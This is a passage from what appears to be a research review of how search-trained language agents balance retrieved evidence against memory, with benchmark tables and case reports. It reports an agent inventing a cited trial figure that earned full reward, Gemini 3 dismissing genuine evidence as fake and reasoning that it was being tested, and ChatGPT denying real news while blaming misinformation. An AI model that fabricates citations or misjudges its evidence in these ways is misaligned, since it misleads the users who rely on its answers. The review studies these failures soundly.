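How much an agent searches also depends on how useful searching was during training. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Search-R1, trained agents with search engines of different quality. When the engine returned random noise, the agents learned to avoid searching altogether. With BM25, an older method that matches keywords, they searched often but inefficiently. Dense retrievers, which match queries to passages by meaning, made learning more stable.

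This result is the most direct evidence that outcome reward adjusts how much an agent relies on documents to match their average quality. The agents stopped searching because searches brought no reward, even though nobody had told them that the engine was useless.

However, the agents did not have to judge individual pages. Random text is never useful, so an agent loses nothing by never searching. Random text also suggests no rival answer, so it is a poor substitute for a page that contradicts memory. If a search engine returned good pages for most questions and fluent falsehoods for the rest, never searching and always trusting the results would both lead to wrong answers. The noise experiment doesn't show what an agent would learn from such an engine.

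Agents trained with a reasonably good search engine generally still worked with a different one at test time, and better engines led to better answers. The engines differed in how well they found relevant text, so these results don't show how agents would handle a switch to an engine that returns false text.

### Teaching agents when to search

Several teams have tried to reduce over-search by changing the reward. The simplest approach subtracts a small amount for each search. Lin and colleagues tested a version that gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − 0.05 × (number of searches) and a wrong answer 0. They also re-tested IKEA, a method from Huang and colleagues (2025), which likewise gives correct answers a higher reward when they needed fewer searches. IKEA also gives a small bonus for searching when the answer is wrong, so an agent that doesn't know the answer is better off searching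 than guessing.

Lin and colleagues' own method, AdaSearch, separates the decision from the answer:

1. The model trains on each question under two prompts, one that allows only memory and one that allows searching. Both use the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.
2. The model answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that memory is enough, and otherwise "no".
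3. The model then trains to reason about each question and predict its label.
4. In use, the model makes this prediction first, and the prediction determines which of the two prompts it gets.

The table gives averages over the seven test sets, in percent:

| Model and training | Accuracy | Skipped the search when memory was enough | Memory was enough when it skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
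| Qwen2.5-3B, search penalty | 33.2 | 76.8 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, IKEA | 35.3 | 53.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AdaSearch | 36.0 | 68.8 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Search-R1 | 40.7 | 1.1 | 47.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, search penalty | 36.2 | 79.0 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, IKEA | 37.5 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AdaSearch | 39.0 | 71.4 | 53.0 |

AdaSearch makes better decisions than the other methods and loses about two points of accuracy compared with always searching. But when the Qwen version decided that its memory was enough, it was wrong more often than not (last column). Some of the answers counted as wrong were probably right in substance but failed the exact match, and since overall accuracy fell so little, searching would often have failed on these questions too. Even so, a small model trained specifically to recognize what it knows does so only moderately well, and weighing a page against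 memory depends on the same ability.

Wu and colleagues instead used the model's confidence, measured as the lowest probability it assigned to any token in its search queries. For four 3-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1, they generated five responses per question and compared the most confident with the least confident. The most confident responses were more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. They then continued training one model, rewarding correct answers only when this confidence was above 0.4. Errors in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, while unnecessary searches barely changed (21.1% to 19.9%). When they used this reward from the start of training, the model did not learn to search effectively.

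All of these methods act before the agent has read any retrieved documents. An agent that skips a search avoids a possible conflict, but skipping doesn't show how the agent would have resolved it.

### Whether the agent uses what it finds

A search agent can retrieve the correct answer and still fail to give it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 3-billion-parameter agent trained on exact-match reward retrieved text containing the correct answer in 59.5% of attempts but answered correctly in 36.0%. It therefore scored 0 in at least 23.5% of attempts despite having retrieved the correct answer.

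Wang and colleagues tried to improve matters by training in two stages. In the first, the agent earns 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, whatever it then answers. In the second, it earns the usual reward for a correct answer. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model were as follows, in percent:

| | Attempts with a search fault | Correct answer retrieved | Correct final answer |
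| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary outcome reward | 23.4 | 59.5 | 36.0 |
| After stage 1 | 14.6 | 62.6 | 29.2 |
| After stage 2 | 7.0 | 64.5 | 40.3 |

The agent improved at searching and at answering, but the difference between the last two columns stayed about the same, at 24.2 points. When stage 1 ran longer than about 50 steps, the agent kept getting better at finding the answer, but its final answers suddenly got much worse.

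Combining a reward for finding the answer with one for stating it works less well than training in two stages. In the follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues gave a wrong answer an extra 0.1 if the correct one appeared in the retrieved text. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, by as much as 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 points in the fourth. They conclude that agents already learn to write good queries from a reward for correct answers. Wang and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally, and their agent scored 35.0%, compared with 36.3% for two-stage training and 33.6% for the ordinary reward.

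Some of the missed answers may be cases where the agent kept its remembered answer despite the retrieved documents. Others could be misreadings, wrong choices among several passages, or correct answers in the wrong format. Telling these apart would require comparing each wrong final answer with the agent's closed-book answer to the same question.

### Retrieving evidence and then ignoring it

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) argue in *MedAgent-R1* that outcome reward teaches agents to answer from memory and cite pages for appearance. Their agent answers mostly multiple-choice medical questions by searching clinical guidelines, research abstracts and a database of medical facts. It must then write a short evidence summary in which every claim cites a retrieved text.

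One of their examples concerns a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The agent trained on outcome reward retrieved one guideline and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. In its summary, it added that drugs of this type had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial it had never looked up. The real reduction was 14%, and the 38% figure was for cardiovascular deaths. The recommendation earned full reward despite the false claim. (This was not a knowledge conflict, because no retrieved page gave the correct figure.)

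Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 38,000 written examples, which they had filtered so that the claims followed from the evidence. They then trained it with GRPO on 12,000 further questions, using either an outcome reward or a reward that also checks the claims:

R = correct × gate + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance − 0.1 × searches

"Correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A separate model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the text it cites. If every probability is above 0.7, the gate is 1 and "support" is their average. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and "support" is −0.5, so a correct answer with one unsupported claim gets no credit for being correct. "Relevance" is the share of searches that returned relevant text, and "searches" is the number of searches divided by the maximum.

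To see how much the answers depended on the evidence, Chen and colleagues replaced the retrieved texts with texts for other questions, or with a notice that the search had found nothing. The first three columns give accuracy and the last gives the share of claims that had no citation or did not follow from it, all in percent:

| Training | Real evidence | Irrelevant evidence | No evidence | Unsupported claims |
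| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written examples only | 69.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 | 16.5 |
| Then outcome reward | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.8 | 31.8 |
| Then reward with the gate | 75.1 | 58.5 | 54.6 | 4.7 |

Outcome reward nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. In a 14-billion-parameter version, the share also rose, from 15.2% to 30.5%. GPT-5.5 judged the claims, and two physicians who checked a sample of 300 agreed with it 91.3% of the time. On the same questions, 25.2% of the released Search-R1 agent's claims were unsupported, although it had not been trained on medicine or on this citation format.

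The swapped evidence lowered the outcome-reward agent's score by 5.2 points and the gate-trained agent's by 16.6. Chen and colleagues take this as the strongest evidence that the outcome-reward agent retrieves texts it does not use. The sizes of these drops are less certain than they look, because the scores with real evidence match the averages on the full test sets, while the other scores appear to come from a subset of 800 questions. This doesn't affect the differences between agents within a column.

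The outcome-reward agent's results also have a more favorable interpretation. When a search returns text about an unrelated disease, an agent should rely on its memory, and this agent did so with 69.4% accuracy. Its memory was also better after reward training, as its score rose by 9.9 points with no evidence but only 4.9 points with real evidence. An agent that can answer more questions from memory gains less from evidence, even if it reads that evidence carefully.

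The agent trained with the gate did worse than the starting model when the evidence was irrelevant or missing. Rewarding it for staying close to its sources made its explanations much easier to check, but apparently also made it less able or less willing to use what it remembered. This could make it more likely to trust a false page over its own memory, but the experiment can't show whether it does, because irrelevant text doesn't support a wrong answer.

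The outcome-reward agent seems to have come to rely more on its memory, whereas the estimate for Search-R1's training suggests that it makes an agent defer too much to retrieved documents. The medical model could already answer more than half of its mostly multiple-choice questions without evidence, but a small Qwen model fails on most of Search-R1's questions unless it searches. Both results fit the idea that outcome reward favors whichever source is more useful on the training questions.

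### Better recall after reward training

Reward training can also make a model better at answering from memory on general questions. Jin and colleagues trained models on Search-R1's questions with no search engine, as a comparison, and Lin and colleagues did the same on their own set. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven test sets, in percent. The first three columns are all without search:

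| Model and team | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, reasoning first | Trained without search | Trained and tested with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Jin | 18.1 | 10.6 | 27.1 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Jin | 13.4 | 1.5 | 22.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Lin | 11.4 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Lin | 16.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 40.7 |

In Jin and colleagues' results, reward training appears to add about 9 points of recall, but some of that gain is probably not recall. The two teams tested the same untrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning, and one measured 1.5% while the other measured 19.1%. Because the model was the same, the prompt or the way the software extracted the answer must account for most of the difference. Lin and colleagues' gain is 4.0 points for Qwen and 7.6 for Llama when measured against the better of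 the two untrained scores.

The remaining improvement does not appear to come from memorized training answers. Reward training without search raised the 7-billion-parameter instruct model's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that was not in Search-R1's training data, from 40.8% to 53.7%. Supervised training on the same training data gave only 35.4% on TriviaQA, but it beat reward training on Natural Questions, which was in the training data (31.8% compared with 27.0%). This fits the argument in *Beyond Reasoning* that reward training makes existing knowledge easier to recall.

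Training with a search engine may have a similar effect. In Lin and colleagues' test, the released Search-R1 agent answered 27.6% of questions correctly from memory, the same percentage as a model trained without searching. The exact match could be a coincidence, or the test may have used one set of memory labels for both models. If the figure is right, an agent's recall can improve even if it always searches, and an agent that never uses its memory may still have a fairly good one.

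### Which side the agent takes in a conflict

None of these teams reports testing the same model on pages that contradict its memory both before and after search training. Their results therefore can't show whether ordinary search training makes an agent more deferential, more stubborn or better at judging each case. The closest comparison is in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, where ordinary GRPO improved accuracy on misleading documents. But in that experiment the model received documents instead of searching for them, and its training deliberately included bad ones.

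An agent can score lower with search than without it for reasons other than bad pages overriding its memory. On Bamboogle, a small set of questions that each require two facts, the 3-billion-parameter base model scored 22.4% after reinforcement learning without search but only 8.8% after Search-R1's training. The main problem was the agent's formatting. In the follow-up, Jin and colleagues added a reward for using the search and answer markers correctly, and the score rose to 32.3%.

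Lin and colleagues have the data for a better comparison, because they collected answers to every question both from memory and with search. Their 7-billion-parameter agent answered 27.6% of questions correctly from memory and 39.4% with search, a net gain of 11.8 percentage points. Searching could, for example, have corrected 11.8% of the answers and spoiled none, or corrected 21.8% and spoiled 10%. Counting the spoiled answers would give an upper limit on how often over-deference occurred, and reading those cases would show how many involved a page with a wrong answer.

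A comparison before and after training would also have to account for changes in the model's memory. If the 7-billion-parameter model's recall rises from 18.1% to 27.6%, then its remembered answer changes from wrong to right on at least 9.5% of the questions. A correct page on one of these questions contradicts the model's memory before training but agrees with it afterwards. The agent could then appear less likely to favor its memory over a retrieved page, even if it treats pages the same way as before.

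A fair test would show the model pages with correct and incorrect answers before and after training, using only questions to which its closed-book answer stayed the same. It would need a second model trained with the same reward but without a search engine, since better recall alone could make a model more willing to reject pages. It would also need several training runs, because the puzzle experiments often succeeded or failed by chance.

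## Search records of frontier agents and reports from deployed assistants

The small agents in those tests fail on most questions unless they search. Frontier models remember far more, so they have more right answers to lose when a search goes badly. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the social media company Xiaohongshu, examined how models that were current in spring 2026 search. The researchers conclude that these models guess an answer from memory and use the web mainly to confirm it, a pattern they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. But when no search could turn up support for the right answer, the models gave far fewer right answers than they had with no search at all, which fits poorly with that conclusion.

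### What the models could answer without searching

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose writers worked backwards from an answer to a list of obscure clues, so solving one normally takes a lot of browsing. Researchers tested six models without tools, giving each model four attempts per question and counting a question as answered if at least one attempt was right (pass@4). MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp this way. Across the six models and four benchmarks, success without tools averaged 38.9% and never fell below 20.4%.

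Knowing more beforehand gave a model little advantage once it could search. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4% of questions from memory and 69.8% with tools, while MiniMax went from 44.5% to 73.0%. Tools therefore reduced MiniMax's lead from 24.1 points to 3.2.

Some of this memory may consist of leaked answers. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar benchmark from Tencent, cites an Anthropic finding that BrowseComp answers have got into public data. How an answer got into the model's weights makes little difference to a knowledge conflict, but leaks do matter for scores on the live web, where an agent could also find a leaked answer while searching.

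### Where the queries came from

For a closer look at the searches, the researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of the benchmark with a fixed library of documents and labels showing which ones support each answer. They traced where the key information in each query first appeared. If it appeared first in the model's own reasoning, they called the query model-originated, and if it appeared first in a search result, retrieval-originated. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds. (The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes the study's chart as showing a rise to 70 to 80%.)

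This is weaker evidence of reliance on memory than it sounds. A model can work out a new idea from pages it has just read, and that idea will still first appear in its reasoning. A query built from the question's own clues also doesn't clearly fit either category. And if the clues never name the subject, guessing candidates and checking them is a sensible way to search.

The study also measured how often, after a model retrieved a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in its reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM-5.1.

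Some of the unused evidence may be harmless, since a model might retrieve a page that only repeats a clue it has already settled, or return to a page after more than three rounds. Some may be stubborn override, but the study does not compare the unused evidence with the models' closed-book answers. The figures still show that retrieving the right page is often not enough for a frontier model.

### The evidence-blocked test

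The researchers then removed every supporting document from the library. The models could search as before, but the results contained only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant and don't help. The table gives pass@4 in percent:

| Model | No search | Search with supporting documents removed | Share of closed-book success lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 82% |
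| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 91% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 69% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 86% |
| Average | 26.1 | 6.2 | 76% |

These models lost about three quarters of their closed-book success, whereas a model that answered from memory would have scored about the same in both columns. The researchers' interpretation can still hold if the models use memory to choose what to search for but commit to an answer only when a document supports it. In that case, "intrinsic knowledge dependence" describes only how the models choose their queries. Their need for a supporting document looks more like too little trust in memory.

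It is hard to draw that conclusion, though, because the study does not separate the failures into wrong answers, refusals to answer and searches that reached a limit before finishing, each of which would mean something different.

**Misleading documents.** A model over-defers if it adopts a different answer because a hard negative pointed to it. The researchers suggest something like this, writing that searching can pull models away from correct answers, but they do not report how many of the wrong answers appeared in a hard negative. A rerun with only irrelevant documents in the library would help, because hard negatives could not have caused any loss that remained.

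**Abstention.** According to the study's appendices, the closed-book instructions told the model to commit to its best answer and make an educated guess when uncertain. If a GLM or Kimi model used up its budget while still reasoning, the software could open the answer field for it, forcing it to write something. The default search instructions asked for a rigorous investigation with cross-checked sources and told the model to avoid "unsupported speculation". When uncertain, a model following these instructions would guess in the closed-book condition but abstain when searching, and the grader counts a missing answer as wrong.

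The wording of the default search prompt can't be the full explanation, because the Kimi models used their own search prompt and got the lowest blocked scores. But like the other models, they had been told to guess in the closed-book condition.

Evidence from other agents suggests that abstention may account for only a small part of the loss. When *EchoSpec* (2026) deleted the primary evidence for a set of questions, every model it tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often. If the frontier models behaved similarly, most of their failures would be wrong answers. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests whether models recover from their own wrong closed-book answers, and uses a judge to label each closed-book answer as correct, wrong or abstaining. Labeling the blocked runs the same way would show how many of the failures were abstentions.

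A model looking for a page that no longer exists has no clear point at which to stop. The general search setup allowed 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of context. When a model reached either limit, the software prompted it for a final answer based on the information gathered so far, which steers it away from a guess it made at the start. The study does not report how often the models reached a limit.

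Running out of tool calls can lower an agent's accuracy. *EvoBrowseComp* allowed 40 tool calls, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its highest reasoning effort exceeded that limit on 75.5% of the English questions and answered 16.5% correctly. At the next-lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and answered 34.5% correctly. A limit of 250 steps is much higher, but in the blocked test the search could never succeed.

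"Abandoned" may also be too strong a word for a statistical reason. Pass@4 counts a question as correct if any of four attempts is right, so one lucky guess is enough. If a model had the same chance on every question, a 7.3% chance per attempt would give a pass@4 of 26.1%. Real questions vary, and the models surely knew some answers firmly. But an answer that appears in only one of four attempts is hardly a belief, and a model that fails to produce it during a search has not necessarily abandoned one. A better test would use only the questions a model gets right in all four closed-book attempts.

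The prompts, the limits and the scoring probably account for some of the average loss of 19.9 points, but probably not all of it, since MiniMax fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The safest conclusion is that these models did not reliably fall back on memory when a search found nothing.

### Whether search training is responsible

The choice of training questions could be one cause of this behavior. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a recipe for training search agents that drops or gives lower priority to any question a baseline model answers correctly in at least one of several closed-book attempts, because such questions may not require a search. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it removes nearly all the cases in which memory is right and a document is wrong, so c(1 − r) in the earlier formula is close to zero. An agent trained this way would almost never earn a reward by answering from memory.

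That would explain the blocked results, but nothing shows that it happened. The training data of GLM, Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek are not public, and the researchers had no copies of these models from before search training. They therefore can't use their records to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of pre-training, instruction tuning or the prompt.

*EchoSpec* compares a small model before and after training. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of questions whose evidence had been deleted. After at most 100 steps of Search-R1's training, it abstained on 3 to 14%, depending on the run. The exact-match reward gives no credit for abstaining and occasionally gives credit for a guess, so an agent that trains only on answerable questions has no reason to abstain. All three runs showed this effect of outcome reward. The comparison shows that the trained agent answers when it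 lacks evidence, but not whether it takes those answers from memory or from whichever retrieved page came closest to answering the question.

### Facts less than 90 days old

The researchers wrote 335 questions to test search without help from memory. Each depends on a fact published in the previous 90 days. They drew on databases of news, films, games, sports, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities, and left out anything famous. One question is to name an art film made by two production companies, one of which is named after a 1970s budgeting method that starts each cycle from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026. The researchers discarded any question that one of three human testers could solve within 30 minutes.

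Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the average percentage of correct attempts was as follows:

| Model | BrowseComp | Recent facts | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
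| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The study reports drops of roughly 25 to 40 points, but its scores show drops of 13.8 to 35.8. It also says that the models' rankings on BrowseComp no longer predict their rankings on recent facts. That is mostly due to DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. The rank correlation calculated from the table is 0.77 with that model and 0.92 without it.

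The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of memory. As support, they report that people using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. They also found that the models needed only a few turns for many BrowseComp questions, as one would expect if a model already suspects the answer. These quick successes largely disappeared on recent facts.

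The sizes of the drops fit this explanation less well. MiniMax had answered almost twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory as GLM 5.1 had, yet its score fell slightly less. Kimi-K2.5 lost 30.1 points but could answer only 19.7% from memory with four attempts, so losing the answers it already knew can't account for the whole drop. Partial knowledge may have helped it choose good candidates on BrowseComp, as the researchers believe. Leaked answers on the live web may also have raised its BrowseComp score, or the search service that all the models used may cover obscure new pages poorly.

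The study's title asks whether search agents are searching or just verifying what they already know, and the results also answer that question. A model that gets under 2% right without tools and 43% with them has found nearly all of those answers in documents. Models showed a similar gap on *EvoBrowseComp*, whose answers depend on facts from 2026. On its English questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.0% without tools and 46.2% with them, and Kimi-K2.6 went from 0.0% to 31.0%. The models can discover answers they don't already know, but they do so less often than their BrowseComp scores suggest.

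However, neither benchmark provides much evidence about conflicts. If a model has never come across a particular eight-minute film, it has no belief about the film that a page could contradict. Recent events create a conflict when they make something the model learned out of date, such as who holds an office or what year it is. The public evidence on these conflicts comes mainly from people's conversations with assistants.

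### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* recounts that the model's pre-training data ended in 2024 and that it would not accept that the year was 2025. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The model accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed supposed signs of forgery in the images. When he noticed that he had left the search tool off and turned it on, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, accepted the date and apologized. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) gives a similar account from the same week, but the press reports are all based on Karpathy's own posts.

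The model disputed documents that the user supplied, but it accepted similar information at once when its own search tool returned it. This distinction is sensible, since a user can fake a screenshot more easily than a whole set of search results. It is also a reason not to generalize too far from the single-document tests, in which the older Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a lone false sentence almost every time.

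*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post by a newsletter writer, describes asking Gemini 3 to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. According to the summary of its reasoning that the writer could see, the model decided to treat the text as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025 and continued editing.

The most useful report, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, concerns a model that was searching. In it, a user of Gemini 3 Pro describes several queries from February 2026. When asked who led the Department of War, the model found news pages from 2026 and wrote in its reasoning that they suggested "alternate reality or satire", but then correctly answered Pete Hegseth. On another query, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that it was being tested, and decided to answer as if they were real. The user says that the model nearly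 always reached a reasonable answer in the end.

These cases count as successes under the definitions of the two error rates, because the model's memory was out of date and it adopted the page's answer. But the model had judged the pages to be fake and answered as if they were real. It would presumably do the same with a page that really was fake, so its correct answers don't show that it can tell reliable pages from unreliable ones. The cases also show that an agent's written reasoning can be a poor guide to which source its answer will follow.

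Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that the model "may revert to its training data" if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs have never existed. The guide advises developers to state that the provided context is the only source of truth for the session. That should help with news that seems implausible given the model's training data, but it would also remove any protection against false documents, as a similar instruction did in Jeripity Venkata's tests.

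### ChatGPT and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, Wired magazine asked several assistants why this had happened, using the free default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the results. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", said that Maduro was still in power, and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers, also rejected the premise and said he remained president as of late 2025. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, according to Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

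Both assistants probably denied the news because they hadn't read it, not because they had read it and didn't believe it. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University describes asking ChatGPT the same question on 5 January. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. Since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, the Tow Center blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud and given it fewer computing resources, which could have led to an answer from old data.

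The retest alone doesn't prove this, because far more coverage was available two days later. But news organizations had already reported the capture when Wired asked, and two other assistants answered correctly that morning. Marcus also found that ChatGPT's answer was corrected within a couple of hours. He suspects OpenAI patched it by hand, though a search the second time would explain the change equally well.

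If so, the case belongs with the unchecked answers that Phukan and colleagues found. An assistant that has not searched can compare its memory only with the user's word, and users often ask questions with false premises, so rejecting an astonishing claim can be reasonable. Failing to look the claim up first is harder to defend, particularly when the assistant then blames misinformation.

The companies' public statements describe access to the web but not how much their models rely on what they find there. CJR quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT "will choose to search the Web based on what you ask", Perplexity as promising real-time web content, and Anthropic as saying that its search tool gives Claude access to information beyond its knowledge cutoff. In these statements, none of the three companies explains what its model should do when a search result contradicts its memory.

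Karpathy's conversation is enough to show that a frontier model does not accept every document it receives. It can't show how often such refusals happen, because people share the strange conversations and nobody counts the rest. It also can't identify the cause, because a deployed assistant combines a model with hidden instructions and an automatic system for deciding when to search, and the company can change any of them overnight. Attributing a denial to distrust of search results would require a log showing that the assistant had opened a page about the event before denying it, and none of the published accounts of the Maduro denials includes such a log.

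## Experiments that change the evidence an agent receives

Researchers who choose the evidence themselves know what a model has read, and they can change one piece of it and ask the same question again. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* starts with wrong answers that models gave from memory and measures what evidence it takes to correct them. *DRNoise* (2026) instead adds a false page to good ones. In some of these tests the agents seem unable to give up a wrong answer, and in others they drop a correct one as soon as a page contradicts it.

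### Replaying a model's own mistake

Four open-weight models (Qwen3.5-35B, Nemotron-3-Nano, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b) first answered the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus from memory. The researchers kept each wrong answer and later put it back into the conversation. For example, Nemotron answered "Field Museum of Natural History" to a question whose correct answer is the Fort Smith Museum of History. This produced 1,843 usable model-question pairs.

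Each model then answered again with one of four amounts of evidence:

- no passages at all
- neutral passages on the topic, containing neither the right answer nor the mistake
- partial evidence, from relevant documents that lack the answer itself
- complete evidence, up to 3,000 words that include the right answer

The conversation either left the mistake out or included it in one of three forms: a guess by the assistant ("My best guess is ..., but I'm not sure"), an assertion by the assistant ("The answer is ..."), or a claim that the user insisted on and asked the model to confirm. For a given model, question and amount of evidence, the passages and their order stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the earlier statement.

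The table gives the results with complete evidence, the first column in percent and the others in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy, mistake not mentioned | Change if the assistant had asserted it | Change if the user insists on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron | 73.2 | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| Gemma | 96.5 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss | 94.9 | −2.0 | −12.6 |

The first column is the most informative about parametric memory. Each model had answered all its questions wrongly from memory, yet three of the four were right more than 93% of the time when given the right passage with no mention of the old answer. The rate of stubborn override was therefore at most 6.3% for Qwen3.5, 5.1% for gpt-oss and 3.5% for Gemma. For Nemotron it was at most 26.8%, and may have been much lower, since some of its errors were probably new wrong answers rather than repeats of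 the old one.

These memories were probably easy to overturn, though. BrowseComp-Plus questions are obscure, and the researchers collected only one closed-book answer to each, so many of the wrong answers must have been guesses. In their single-document tests, Xie and colleagues at least dropped the questions on which a model's belief was evidently not firm.

Nemotron's losses do seem to come from sticking to the earlier mistake. After a confident earlier answer, it lost 102 correct answers and gained 18, and in 82 of the 102 it went back to the mistake. When the user insisted, it lost 179 and went back to the mistake in 166 of them. Under insistence, gpt-oss lost 67 correct answers, but it replaced 34 with an abstention and only 19 with the mistake. The insisting user also asks for confirmation, and the scoring counts "I can't confirm that" as an abstention, so some of gpt-oss's 12.6-point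 drop may reflect that request more than a tendency to keep the earlier answer.

All the models repeated the earlier mistake more often when the evidence was weaker. After a confident earlier answer, the mistake made up 95.2% of the committed answers with no evidence, 81.8% with neutral passages, 53.2% with partial evidence and 9.2% with complete evidence. An agent that weighs evidence should show this ordering, but 81.8% is too high for passages that don't support the mistake, especially since the same models could abstain. Gemma abstained on 383 questions with neutral passages when the conversation left the mistake out, but adopted the mistake on 160 of them when the assistant had asserted it.

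### A stated answer is not a silent memory

The model's weights are the same in every column of that table, so the differences between columns come from text in the conversation. A remembered answer affects the output only by making some words more probable. Once the answer appears in the conversation, the model can also copy it, try to stay consistent with it, or treat it as a report from someone who might know.

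In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model changes its answer less often when it can see that answer. Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. It then received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and chose again. In half of the conditions its first answer stayed visible, and in the other half the researchers overwrote it with "xx". The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it couldn't. Some of the changes in the hidden condition were random variation between samples, but a visible answer evidently suppressed that too, since the model never switched when it could see its answer and got agreeing advice or none.

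Kumaran and colleagues also found that the model gave opposing advice much more weight than agreeing advice, which is inconsistent with Bayes' rule. The same model can therefore hold too firmly to an answer it can see and still give too much weight to advice that contradicts it.

The replayed mistakes therefore measure something narrower than trust in parametric memory. They also appear in a finished turn, whereas a search agent would write down a first guess in the middle of its reasoning. The wording of a guess seems to matter more than who made it. In runs with search, agents kept a wrong hint from the user more often than one from the assistant (20.3% of episodes compared with 14.7%). With identical wording, the average difference was zero, because a 7-point difference for Qwen3.5 offset a 7-point difference in the opposite direction for Nemotron.

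### Pages listed first and never opened

With the search tool on, an agent must find the evidence before it can weigh it. Qwen3.5 and Nemotron searched the BrowseComp-Plus library for up to 20 rounds. Each search returned five titles with short previews, and the agent could open any page it liked. A hedged wrong guess at the start raised the share of episodes ending in that answer from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron, over 100 questions each. (A few of the guesses weren't the model's own. If a model had no wrong answer to a question, the researchers borrowed one from a similar question.)

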